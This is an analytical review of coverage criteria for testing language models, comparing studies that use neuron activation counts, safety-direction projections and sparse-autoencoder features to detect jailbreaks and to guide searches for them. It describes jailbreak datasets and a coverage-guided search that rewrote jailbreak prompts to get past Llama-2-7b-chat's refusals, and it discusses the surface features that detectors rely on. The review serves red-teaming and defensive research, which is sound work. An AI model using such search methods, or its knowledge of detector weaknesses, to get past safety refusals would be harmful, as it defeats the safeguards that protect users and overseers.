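The neuron and layer criteria were designed mostly for image classifiers, and studies of them on transformers seem to disagree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that jailbreak prompts raise coverage much more than ordinary prompts do. Their detector, which uses counts of active neurons, told the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that texts a model gets wrong raise coverage barely more than texts with harmless typing errors. Both results can be right, because recognising a known kind of attack is a different task from finding an unknown fault.

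### Storage and running time

Zhou and colleagues ruled out most criteria before running them. Storing the hidden states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, which they estimated was 0.0002% of what the training data would need. This implies about 2.6 million terabytes for the full training set, which rules out surprise coverage because it compares each input with the training activations. K-multisection coverage and the two boundary criteria need only each neuron's lowest and highest activations, but finding them still requires running the model over all its training data. The researchers also excluded neuron path coverage, which suits only small networks, and causality-aware coverage, which took hundreds of times longer to run than neuron coverage.

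The remaining criteria were neuron coverage, top-k neuron coverage, top-k neuron patterns, neural coverage and a version of TensorFuzz's distance rule that counts clusters of activation vectors.

Ren and colleagues chose a different set of criteria. They trained each model further on a specific task, so they could take the neuron ranges from that task's data and keep the three range-based criteria. They made causality-aware coverage practical by applying it to only three layers. They dropped the top-k criteria, which must sort every layer's activations for each input, and the relevance-based ones, which suit only models that assign labels. They also dropped criteria that count paths through several layers, because there are too many paths. Three consecutive layers of 4,096 neurons each contain about 69 billion. The two studies therefore have only neuron coverage and neural coverage in common.

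Neuron coverage takes little memory because it stores one yes-or-no value per neuron. Neural coverage stores an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is 16.8 million entries, or about 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Criteria that respond to combinations of neurons, as DeepXplore's clown example requires, therefore become impractical first as models grow.

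### Four kinds of query in Llama 2

Before testing any criterion, Zhou and colleagues checked whether a model's hidden states differ between kinds of query at all. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model with 32 transformer blocks (a block is one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer), 200 queries of each of four kinds:

- ordinary questions and instructions
- paraphrases of the ordinary queries, written by GPT-4
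- harmful requests that the model should refuse
- jailbreak prompts, made by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests

K-means clustering of the hidden states from blocks 4, 9, 16 and 31 put the ordinary queries and their paraphrases in the same cluster at all four blocks. The harmful requests and the jailbreaks shared a cluster at block 4, but they moved apart in later blocks and were clearly separate by block 31.

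The hidden states in this experiment carry information about the kind of query, but the kinds also differ in topic and wording. The jailbreaks contain character strings that rarely occur in ordinary text, so their hidden states may differ for that reason rather than because the model failed to refuse. The separation appears late, which is some evidence against this explanation, since the strings are in the input from the first block.

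### Coverage by criterion, layer and token

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary queries, then either added 500 queries of another kind or replaced 500 of the originals with them. The jailbreaks this time came from JailBreakV, a collection of harmful requests wrapped in templates. The table shows the change in attention-layer coverage, averaged over the four models.

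| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 harmful requests added | 500 jailbreaks added | 500 jailbreaks swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | +6.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | +7.5% | +11.3% | +17.4% | +5.6% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | +33.0% | +24.6% | +33.0% | −0.3% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | +24.1% | +23.3% | +45.9% | +15.9% |
| Neural coverage | +2.8% | +1.7% | +44.0% | +41.0% |

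In their view, a good criterion should respond strongly to jailbreaks and barely to paraphrases on every model. They judged neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage the best by this standard. The pattern count rises with almost every new prompt. On Llama, 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 patterns. Neural coverage has the widest gap between paraphrases and jailbreaks, but most of that gap comes from OPT-125M, where jailbreaks more than doubled the score, compared with a 5% increase on Llama.

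The last column is the fairest comparison because the suite stays at 1,500 queries. Jailbreaks activate neurons that the same number of ordinary questions leave inactive, but other results suggest that this has little to do with faults. OPT and Pythia have no safety training, so jailbreaks have no refusals to overcome. Yet Pythia's neuron coverage rose by 24.1% when the jailbreaks were added, the largest rise of the four models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cause in such models may be unusual templates and instructions. This could also explain much of the rise in Llama and Gemma.

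On Llama, adding plainly harmful requests raised neuron coverage by 10.4%, compared with 18.9% for jailbreaks. Llama is trained to refuse plainly harmful requests, so prompts that probably expose no fault produced more than half the increase that jailbreaks did. The true share may be higher, because the 500 harmful requests seem to include about 130 duplicates, since they added exactly 370 new patterns on both OPT and Llama.

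Zhou and colleagues also compared parts of the model by how much more coverage grew from jailbreaks than from paraphrases. For neuron coverage, this gap was between 6.0 and 19.3 percentage points in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and between 0.8 and 4.3 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The gap for top-k neuron coverage was also larger in the attention layers, except on Llama, where it was larger in the feed-forward layers. The most responsive blocks for neuron coverage were 5 to 21 out of 32 in Llama and 23 to 33 out of 36 in Pythia, so a tester with a new model would have to find them by experiment.

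The gap was generally widest at the last token of the prompt, and in the three larger models it shrank over the first ten generated tokens. A tester can therefore read the signal during prefill, without generating an answer.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activation counts

The 93.61% figure comes from a separate experiment. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each block's attention layer, which gave 12 numbers for OPT and 32 for Llama. They trained a small neural network on the counts from 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks. The table shows its accuracy on six test sets, which include kinds of query it had not seen in training.

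| Test set | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 97.0% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| TruthfulQA (ordinary questions, new kind) | 95.5% | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| JailBreakV jailbreaks | 91.4% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Optimised character strings (new kind) | 88.5% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepInception jailbreaks (new kind) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Masterkey jailbreaks (new kind) | 99.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
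| Average | 95.2% | 93.9% | 91.7% |

The detector did much better than the alternatives, which included a filter for improbable text and a rule that assigned each prompt to the nearest cluster of hidden states. On Llama, the cluster rule caught nearly every jailbreak but also flagged every TruthfulQA question. The detector transferred to unseen attacks, which is evidence that it learned something general. It was weakest on the optimised strings, which look least like the templates it was trained on.

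Most prompts that a deployed model receives are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the Llama detector, which wrongly flags 4.4% of ordinary instructions, would raise about 44 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught. The test sets also leave out plain harmful requests and harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so it is unclear whether the detector responds to the harmful content or to the template.

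The detector receives only the number of active neurons in each block, not which ones they are. It also never compares a prompt with earlier ones, so it does not use coverage in the usual sense.

In a second application, which does use coverage, Zhou and colleagues flagged a query as worth testing if it raised neuron coverage by more than the average paraphrase did. This rule classified 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks with 84% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. But the paraphrases reworded queries already in the suite, so they had little coverage to add. A new harmless question might pass the threshold as easily as a jailbreak.

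### Errors compared with noise

Ren and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these effects and ran it on the three main types of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text and, in these tests, assign it a label. Decoder-only models such as Llama 2 write one token at a time, as chat models do. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 read one text and write another. Most of the tasks were classification, such as sorting news stories by subject, so most of the faults were wrong labels.

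One study made two edited copies of each of 5,000 texts that a model had labelled correctly. The noise copy had small changes to letters or words that left the model's label unchanged. For the error copy, an attack program made similar changes that caused the model to get the label wrong. In one example, the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" does not affect its decision, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reverses it. The study added each set of copies to the original texts and measured the rise in coverage. If coverage tracks errors, the error copies should add clearly more.

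The table shows the rise in percentage points for the main criteria.

| Criterion | Decoder-only, noise | Decoder-only, errors | Encoder-only, noise | Encoder-only, errors | Encoder-decoder, noise | Encoder-decoder, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
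| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Across all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, Ren and colleagues report 0.32% extra coverage from errors. They give 0.28% elsewhere, and their published differences average about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are small next to the roughly 4.6 points that noise alone added on average, so nearly all of the rise in coverage comes from adding new texts, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

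The gap was small but mostly consistent across repeated samples, except for neural coverage, whose results changed with the order of the inputs. The gap may partly reflect the size of the edits, because an attack program may have to change more of a text to reverse a label than a random edit does.

Two results on decoder-only models differ from the average, which matters for chat models. Neuron coverage at the strictest threshold rose more than twice as much with errors as with noise, and causality-aware coverage also distinguished errors from noise. These are only two of many settings, but they are the most worth repeating on a model with safety training.

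Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. In a 20-token text, a neuron that outputs 1.0 on one token and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, well below any of their thresholds. Averaging suits a criterion meant to ignore noise, but it could also hide a fault that shows up at one word. Zhou and colleagues instead used activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole query. Nobody has repeated the comparison of errors and noise at that token. Ren and colleagues had no reason to want a weak result, since one of them, Lei Ma, led the work on DeepGauge, which introduced three of the criteria in the table.

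### Coverage as a measure of variety

The same criteria did better as measures of variety. In the first test, Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets of lightly edited copies of a small subset, one the same size and one larger. A good criterion should score the different texts highest, the larger set of copies next and the smaller set last. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations on the classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. Most of the classification failures came from neural coverage and from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where BERT's neurons were all active from the start.

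Yuan and colleagues assumed this ranking for neural coverage, and Kim and colleagues disputed it for images. Even if the ranking is right, it favors varied texts, and a tester can measure that variety without access to the model.

The second test varied the labels. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts with one label, 5,000 texts with that label, and 5,000 texts split between two labels. They expected coverage to rise in that order, and it did in 30 of 33 configurations. A rise from the first set to the second is easy to achieve, because doubling the number of texts tends to activate more neurons whatever the texts contain. Comparing the second set with the third is more informative because they are the same size, but anyone with a labelled test set can count its labels without measuring coverage.

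### Guided search in three studies

Coverage may still help guide a search even if it is a poor measure of a test suite's quality, and all three groups that tried this on language models reported gains. The third paper, *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024), proposes nine criteria. Four take the mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis of each attention head's output (a head is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) and measure how much of that statistic's range the test suite reaches. Three count the neurons that, while the model generates its answer, are active at any token, active at many tokens, or among the most active in their layer. The last two divide up the range of the model's uncertainty about its next token, and need only its output probabilities, not its internal activations.

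Ren and colleagues began with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions of the method kept variants that raised coverage and edited them again.

| Search | Wrongly labelled variants out of 10,000 | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | not given |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
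| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 4.56% and its introduction as 3.35%. The results support only the abstract's figure. The combined search found errors in 20.45% of variants, compared with 15.89% for random changes, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors. Random search would need about 12,900 variants to match the combined search, but without random search's running time, we can't tell which method finds errors faster.

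The gain may come from repeated editing rather than coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, random search altered only the original texts, while the guided searches could alter the same text several times. More edits make an error more likely, and after several edits the original label may no longer be correct. A fair control would also store random variants and edit them again.

Xie and colleagues did include such a control in the LeCov experiments, a random version that used the same search loop but chose at random which variants to keep. They tested three open models for false answers and toxic text, using other models as judges. The best evidence here that coverage helps a search comes from one comparison, in which LLaMA2-7B answered factual questions from the NQ-OPEN dataset. When the search followed neurons active at any token, 86% of the tests exposed a fault, compared with 60%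 for the random version and 70% for AutoDAN-HGA, an established method for generating attack prompts.

This result is still hard to interpret. The variants came from randomly deleting, inserting and swapping words, which can leave a factual question without a correct answer. Faults were also very common, so the result is weak evidence about a model that refuses nearly everything. In another of their experiments, test cases from a single category of question covered 91% of neurons under the winning criterion, which leaves few uncovered neurons to guide a long search.

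Of these searches, only the one by Zhou and colleagues targeted jailbreaks. It started from five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote ten new versions of each prompt, and the version that raised neuron coverage most became the next starting point. A comparison search chose the next starting point at random.

| Round | Successful jailbreaks, guided by coverage | Successful jailbreaks, random choice |
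|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |

Each search produced 250 prompts. The published description doesn't specify whether the success counts are cumulative. If they are, coverage guidance raised the success rate from about 5% to 13%. However, the counts already differed by a factor of three in the first round, when both searches were still rewriting the original five prompts and coverage had not yet affected which prompts were chosen. This suggests that chance contributes substantially to the results. All the successful prompts also descend from those five, and Zhou and colleagues did not group them into distinct faults. They call the experiment preliminary.

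### Detection and discovery

The two main studies conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary questions, which differ from them in subject, length, style and intent as well as in how the model responds. Ren and colleagues compared two versions of the same text, which differ mainly in whether the model gets it right. Most of the difference in coverage disappears in the second comparison. Most likely, neuron coverage mainly reflects the kind of text the model is reading, and jailbreaks are an unusual kind.

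A measure that detects jailbreaks well can still be a poor coverage signal. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each ordinary prompt activates any three of the first six, while each jailbreak activates any five of the same six. Counting active neurons separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. But a few ordinary prompts can cover all six neurons, after which no jailbreak can increase coverage. A harmless Welsh prompt that activates the seventh neuron would increase coverage from 60% to 70%, so a coverage-guided search would keep it and discard any further jailbreaks.

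The two tasks also need different information. A detector learns from labelled examples of the fault, so somebody must already have found some. Red-teamers usually want faults that nobody has labelled, and for those they can only go by whether an input is new, which is weaker guidance. Using the detector to steer a search would make it a directed signal, which would tend to find more faults like the labelled ones.

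Even detection may rely on surface features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined detectors trained on hidden states, which performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Using harmful and harmless texts with controlled wording, they found that the detectors had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well without access to the model. Zhou and colleagues' detector uses counts of active neurons instead of hidden states, so the criticism may not fully apply to it, but it has not been tested with the same controls.

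Ren and colleagues' result may not extend to jailbreaks, because their faults were mostly misspelled texts that received the wrong label, and a model may process a successful jailbreak quite differently. Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse, and a jailbreak must overcome that refusal, which could leave a clearer trace than a wrong label does. Neither study tests this. A tester could take many prompts built from the same jailbreak templates, sort them by whether the model refused or complied, and compare the coverage of equal-sized groups. If the prompts that worked added no more coverage than the ones that failed, neuron coverage would be reflecting the templates rather than whether the jailbreak succeeded.

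## Coverage counted along safety directions in the hidden state

Neuron criteria respond to almost any unusual text, so testers might do better to count only the part of the hidden state that relates to safety. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries this by applying the arithmetic of the older criteria to 64 directions per layer, learned from harmful prompts, instead of thousands of neurons. The resulting scores barely react to everyday harmless prompts, but they are less reliable at separating successful attacks from other harmful requests, and they can miss a kind of harm unlike those in the learning set.

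### Building the directions

Wei and colleagues start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts, preferring those that got past the model's refusals. They run these prompts through the model and record the hidden states at layers 15 to 18 of 32. At each layer they apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. They keep the first 64 directions.

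A prompt's activation along direction $j$ is its projection onto that direction, measured from the average calibration prompt:

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{T}\,(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state, $\mu_0$ is the mean hidden state of the calibration set and $v_j$ is the $j$-th direction. For example, suppose hidden states have three numbers, the mean is (1, 1, 1) and the two directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). A prompt with hidden state (7, 9, 1) differs from the mean by (6, 8, 0), so its activations along the two directions are 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 and −4.8 + 4.8 = 0.

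Projecting a 4,096-dimensional hidden state onto 64 directions at four layers takes about a million multiplications per prompt, a tiny fraction of the number the model performs to read the prompt. The method requires white-box access because the tester needs the hidden states.

The calibration set contains no harmless prompts, so the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another rather than from harmless ones. Many of the directions resemble topics. Wei and colleagues looked up which prompts scored highest on some of the leading directions in Vicuna, an open chat model. The top prompts for one direction were about fake news and manipulated reviews, for another homemade weapons, and for another self-harm.

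### The six criteria

Three of the criteria measure coverage of each direction separately, much as plain neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage do for neurons. The other three measure coverage of combinations of directions.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| SFC | A direction's activation passes a threshold for the first time | 5.0 |
| TKFC | A direction ranks among a prompt's strongest for the first time | Top 2 |
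| FIC | A prompt reaches a new section of a direction's activation range | 10 sections |
| SCC | A prompt falls into a cluster of activation patterns that no earlier prompt reached | 32 clusters |
| PCC | Two directions pass a threshold together on one prompt for the first time | 2.5 |
| CBC | A prompt lies far from the centre of its cluster, in a sparse region between clusters | Distance 8.0 |

A made-up case with four directions and four prompts shows how SFC and PCC differ.

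| Prompt | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $f_4$ | SFC so far | PCC so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| C, a rewording of A | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

Four directions form six pairs. Prompt A activates direction 1 above 5.0 and directions 1 and 2 together above 2.5. The rewording adds nothing to either score. Prompt D activates no direction strongly, so it doesn't raise SFC, but it is the first prompt to combine directions 1 and 3, so it raises PCC. DeepXplore's clown would also raise PCC, because it combined two familiar features in a new way.

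With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs, and one prompt can cover many of them. In an example from Vicuna, a prompt activated 24 directions above the threshold and so covered 276 pairs, or 13.7%.

### Three requirements and the suites that check them

Wei and colleagues want a criterion that responds to successful jailbreaks but not to harmless prompts or paraphrases of prompts already in the suite. They test this on three open chat models of about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-2.5. The harmful prompts come from SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands in ten categories.

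The experiments start with a base suite of harmful requests and add rewordings written by Vicuna, harmless instructions from the public Alpaca collection, or benchmark prompts that the model answered without refusing. The control adds the same number of randomly chosen harmful prompts. In a second set of suites, the new prompts replace old ones, so the size stays fixed.

Adding successful jailbreaks to a test set should raise coverage most, followed by random harmful prompts, while paraphrases and harmless prompts should add almost nothing. If the set's size is fixed, swapping in jailbreaks should raise coverage, and swapping in paraphrases or harmless prompts should lower it.

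The control is better than comparing jailbreaks with ordinary questions, as Zhou and colleagues did. Both sets of added prompts come from the same benchmark, so a criterion can't pass simply by reacting to an odd template. But the calibration prompts also come from that benchmark, and Wei and colleagues favored successful jailbreaks when choosing them. The directions are therefore already fitted to the kind of prompt the last requirement is meant to reward.

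### Results against neuron criteria

The comparison uses the five neuron criteria that Zhou and colleagues found practical for language models. The table gives the change in the average of RACC's six scores and in the average of the five neuron scores, over the three models.

| Change to the base suite | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neuron criteria | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
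| Random harmful prompts added | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases added | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts added | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks added | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Paraphrases swapped in | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
| Harmless prompts swapped in | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Successful jailbreaks swapped in | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

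On these averages, RACC ranks the suites correctly on both benchmarks. The neuron criteria score harmless prompts highest, so a tester using them to grade a safety suite could raise its grade by adding recipes and homework questions.

Plain neuron coverage contributes almost nothing to the 21.56% figure. At the threshold of 0.25 that Wei and colleagues took from Zhou and colleagues, the base suite had already activated 99% to 100% of neurons in every model, and no change to the suite raised the score by more than about 1%. Nearly all of the rise comes from criteria that are raw counts or start close to zero, where a small absolute change becomes a large percentage. For Qwen on SorryBench, for example, the count of top-neuron patterns was 200 for the base suite and rose by exactly 25% for every enlarged suite, regardless of which prompts were added.

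The saturation of plain neuron coverage also conflicts with the 18.9% rise that Zhou and colleagues saw when they added jailbreaks on Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the same models, because coverage that starts at 99% can't rise that much. The two groups must have counted different activations or scaled them differently. Whether neuron coverage can rise on a chat model therefore depends on choices that the term "neuron coverage" doesn't specify.

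RACC has the same weakness on one model, Qwen. SFC started at 0.99 on SorryBench and 1.00 on ORBench, and PCC started at 1.00 on both, so only the other four criteria had much room to rise. This may be because Qwen's hidden states contain larger values and Wei and colleagues used the same thresholds for all three models.

### Entries that break the expected order

Adding successful jailbreaks raised coverage more than adding random harmful prompts in 30 of the 36 comparisons behind the averages, which span six criteria, three models and two benchmarks. Four of the six exceptions are on Vicuna with SorryBench. SFC, for example, rose by 4.59% there with jailbreaks and by 9.51% with random harmful prompts. The other two are on Qwen with ORBench, where two criteria were already saturated and could not rise further.

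Paraphrases are a bigger problem on ORBench. They added 6.74% to the combined score, about 60% of what the same number of random harmful prompts added, though they should add almost nothing. On Llama and Qwen, TKFC rose more with paraphrases than with new harmful prompts. Poor paraphrasing may explain some of this, since a seven-billion-parameter model can easily change what a request asks for when rewording it.

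Wei and colleagues also varied the settings. An earlier version of the paper, which called the method RACA, averaged the results over the models, and jailbreaks scored higher than random harmful prompts in 17 of 18 SorryBench comparisons. The revised paper reports the same kind of test for both benchmarks, but only on Vicuna. There, jailbreaks scored higher in 6 of 48 comparisons, tied in 3 and scored lower in 39. The revision also adds a variant that sets the thresholds automatically from the calibration set, and with it jailbreaks scored higher in only 2 of 12 comparisons. The revised text still describes the jailbreak suite's lead as consistent and substantial, which the tables contradict.

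Random variation in which prompts were drawn probably explains part of this. Three experiments in the paper report the combined score for Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings. In them, jailbreaks led random harmful prompts by 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points. A developer can't reliably use a criterion whose margin varies that much to choose the better of two similar suites.

The requirement to ignore harmless prompts held up much better. Harmless prompts added less coverage than random harmful ones in 43 of the same 48 columns. RACC seems to measure fairly well how widely a suite spreads over harmful subjects, but there is only weak evidence that its scores track whether the model fails on those subjects.

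### Filtering and sampling prompts

In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues also tried RACC as a filter on a stream of new prompts. The filter accepts a prompt only if it raises coverage by more than a fixed amount, set at 0.01 for RACC and 0.0005 for the neuron average.

In the first task, the tester already had 200 harmful prompts and filtered a pool of 50% new harmful prompts, 40% paraphrases and 10% harmless prompts. New harmful prompts made up 70% of what the combined RACC score accepted on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench. For the neuron average, the figures were 39% and 50%. Random selection would have given 50%, so the neuron average was worse than chance on SorryBench and no better than chance on ORBench.

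The other task used a pool of successful and failed jailbreaks in roughly equal numbers.

| Share of accepted prompts that were successful jailbreaks | RACC, combined score | Neuron average |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | 83% | 53% |
| ORBench | 71% | 47% |

For Qwen on SorryBench, the RACC figure was 100%. These percentages cover only the accepted prompts, so a filter that accepts three prompts, all successful, scores 100% even if it discards a hundred other successful ones. The percentages would be more informative alongside the number of successes each filter discarded.

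Sampling successful attacks is harder than grading a suite, and a gap of 24 to 30 points is large. This gap is hard to reconcile with the revised comparisons on Vicuna, in which successful jailbreaks usually added less coverage than random harmful prompts. One explanation is that the failed jailbreaks in the pool may have covered subjects the suite already contained. The calibration set may also explain the gap. If the directions come mostly from prompts that worked, a prompt that activates them strongly is likely to resemble those prompts. The filter would then partly act as a detector trained on examples of successful attacks, which the neuron criteria did not use.

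### Known harms and new ones

The main objection to RACC is that directions learned from known harms can credit only variations on known harms. The geometry makes this precise. Any hidden state splits into a part along the directions and a remainder $r$ at right angles to all of them:

$$h(x)=\mu_0+\sum_{j} f_j(x)\,v_j+r(x)$$

All six criteria depend only on the $f_j$. In the toy case above, a prompt with hidden state (7, 9, 21) has the same activations, 10 and 0, as the prompt at (7, 9, 1). RACC would treat the two prompts as identical even if the third number tracked a kind of harm missing from the calibration set. Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and 64 directions leave out 4,032 of them.

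Adding directions helps only up to a point, because 100 prompts can define at most 99 directions of variation. Wei and colleagues tested projections of 16, 32, 64 and 128 directions and found broadly similar results, but with 128 directions, either the calibration set had more than 100 prompts or some directions were not determined by the data.

Their own experiment with mismatched categories supports the objection. The combined score fell by 25.10% when the harms in the test prompts lay outside the calibration categories. Wei and colleagues take this sensitivity as a sign that RACC measures coverage of the concepts a tester cares about and isn't just a general jailbreak detector. That interpretation is fair for a developer with a fixed list of forbidden subjects. But a red-teamer looking for a failure that nobody has listed would want unfamiliar harms to score higher than familiar ones,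 and they score lower.

The objection can be overstated, because a new harm may well be a mixture of old ones, such as a fraud that also involves harassment, and PCC is designed to reward such mixtures. Even a truly new subject will usually have some projection onto the old directions, which is why the score fell by a quarter and not to zero. The loss depends on how much of a new harm's distinctive activation lies in the remainder, which could be measured directly by comparing the length of $r$ for familiar and unfamiliar harms. A tester could also use the remainder as a second signal and look more closely at prompts for which it is unusually large. However, a change of style would also enlarge the remainder, so this signal would bring back the harmless novelty that RACC was built to exclude.

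It is also unclear whether the 64 directions represent harm at all, even for known categories. Wei and colleagues list the prompt in the ORBench suite that raises each criterion most. For PCC it is a question about how the user's data is protected from hackers, and for CBC it is a question about sexual wellbeing. Neither asks for anything dangerous, but both touch on a sensitive subject, which would be enough to raise the criteria if the directions encode subjects. Alpaca's harmless prompts are an easy test because they are mostly far from such subjects. A harder test would use harmless questions about weapons, hacking or self-harm, matched in wording to the harmful ones.

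Safety directions may not generalise well to unseen prompts. Wang and colleagues plotted hidden states along their main directions of variation and found that malicious texts clustered with cleaned versions that kept their structure but not their harmful meaning. Unfamiliar kinds of text formed separate clusters. Zeming Wei, the lead author of RACC, co-authored that study. In the RACC paper, Wei and colleagues cite it among work they take to suggest that safety directions generalise to unseen prompts, although its results suggest the opposite. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a related problem in a detector reading an early layer, which separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

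If the directions are mostly topics, the natural alternative is to count topics directly. SorryBench already labels its prompts with 44 categories, and counting how many of them a suite includes doesn't require running the model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the directions can group prompts differently from the labels, since the strongest prompts for one direction carried two different labels but all concerned deception. However, they compared RACC only with neuron criteria, not with category counts or the variety of the prompts' text.

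The remaining checks concern stability. The table shows how the combined score on Vicuna and SorryBench changed with the size of the calibration set.

| Calibration prompts | Random harmful prompts added | Successful jailbreaks added | Successful jailbreaks swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.71% | +0.73% | +0.71% |
| 20 | +3.70% | +4.56% | −1.47% |
| 50 | +6.04% | +8.31% | +3.53% |
| 100 | +5.76% | +10.20% | +8.48% |

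Ten prompts are too few because they can define at most nine directions. Wei and colleagues consider 20 reasonable, but swapping in jailbreaks lowered the score at that size, so 50 looks like the safer minimum. Layers 15 to 18 each gave similar results, with scattered misses. On a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, jailbreaks added 7.88% and random harmful prompts added 1.40%. Paraphrases added 2.61%, which is again more than they should.

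All of these tests draw their calibration and test prompts from the same benchmarks, and the largest model tested has 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models remain untested and that their artificial suites may miss failures found in real audits. They also did not use RACC to guide a search that writes new prompts, so their results include no fault that wasn't already in a benchmark.

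## Dictionary features as units for measuring prompt sets

RACC describes a prompt by its position along 64 unlabelled directions. A sparse autoencoder has far more units, often tens of thousands of features learned from general text. Language models can write readable labels for many of these features, so a tester could list the concepts that a prompt set misses instead of reporting only a score. Researchers have used features this way to compare model responses, find gaps in benchmarks and build training data. No published study appears to have checked whether red-team prompt sets that cover more features expose more failures.

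### Turning a prompt into one vector

A sparse autoencoder gives a list of feature strengths for every token. To get one vector per text, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, keep each feature's highest strength over all the tokens. For example, if a dictionary has four features and a three-token prompt gives (0, 2.1, 0, 0), (3.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0, 1.2), the prompt's vector is (3.4, 2.1, 0, 1.2). They call this vector an SAE embedding. Each of its numbers belongs to a labelled feature, so a person can interpret it, unlike the individual numbers in an ordinary sentence embedding.

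Taking each feature's highest strength across a prompt's tokens preserves a concept that appears at a single word, while averaging would dilute it. But longer prompts have more chances to activate features. If an autoencoder keeps 20 features per token, a 10-token prompt can activate at most 200 features and a 100-token prompt at most 2,000. A fair comparison of two prompt sets therefore has to match their total length as well as the number of prompts.

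Jiang and colleagues passed every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a dictionary of 65,536 features trained by the company Goodfire, rather than using activations from the models whose text they studied. An outside tester could do the same without access to the target's weights. But the features would then show how the reader, rather than the target, represents a prompt, which makes the method a sentence encoder with labelled dimensions.

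### Comparing datasets feature by feature

To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of texts in each one that activate a given feature, then subtract one share from the other. They relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, ask a language model to summarise them in at most ten hypotheses, and have another model check each hypothesis against the texts.

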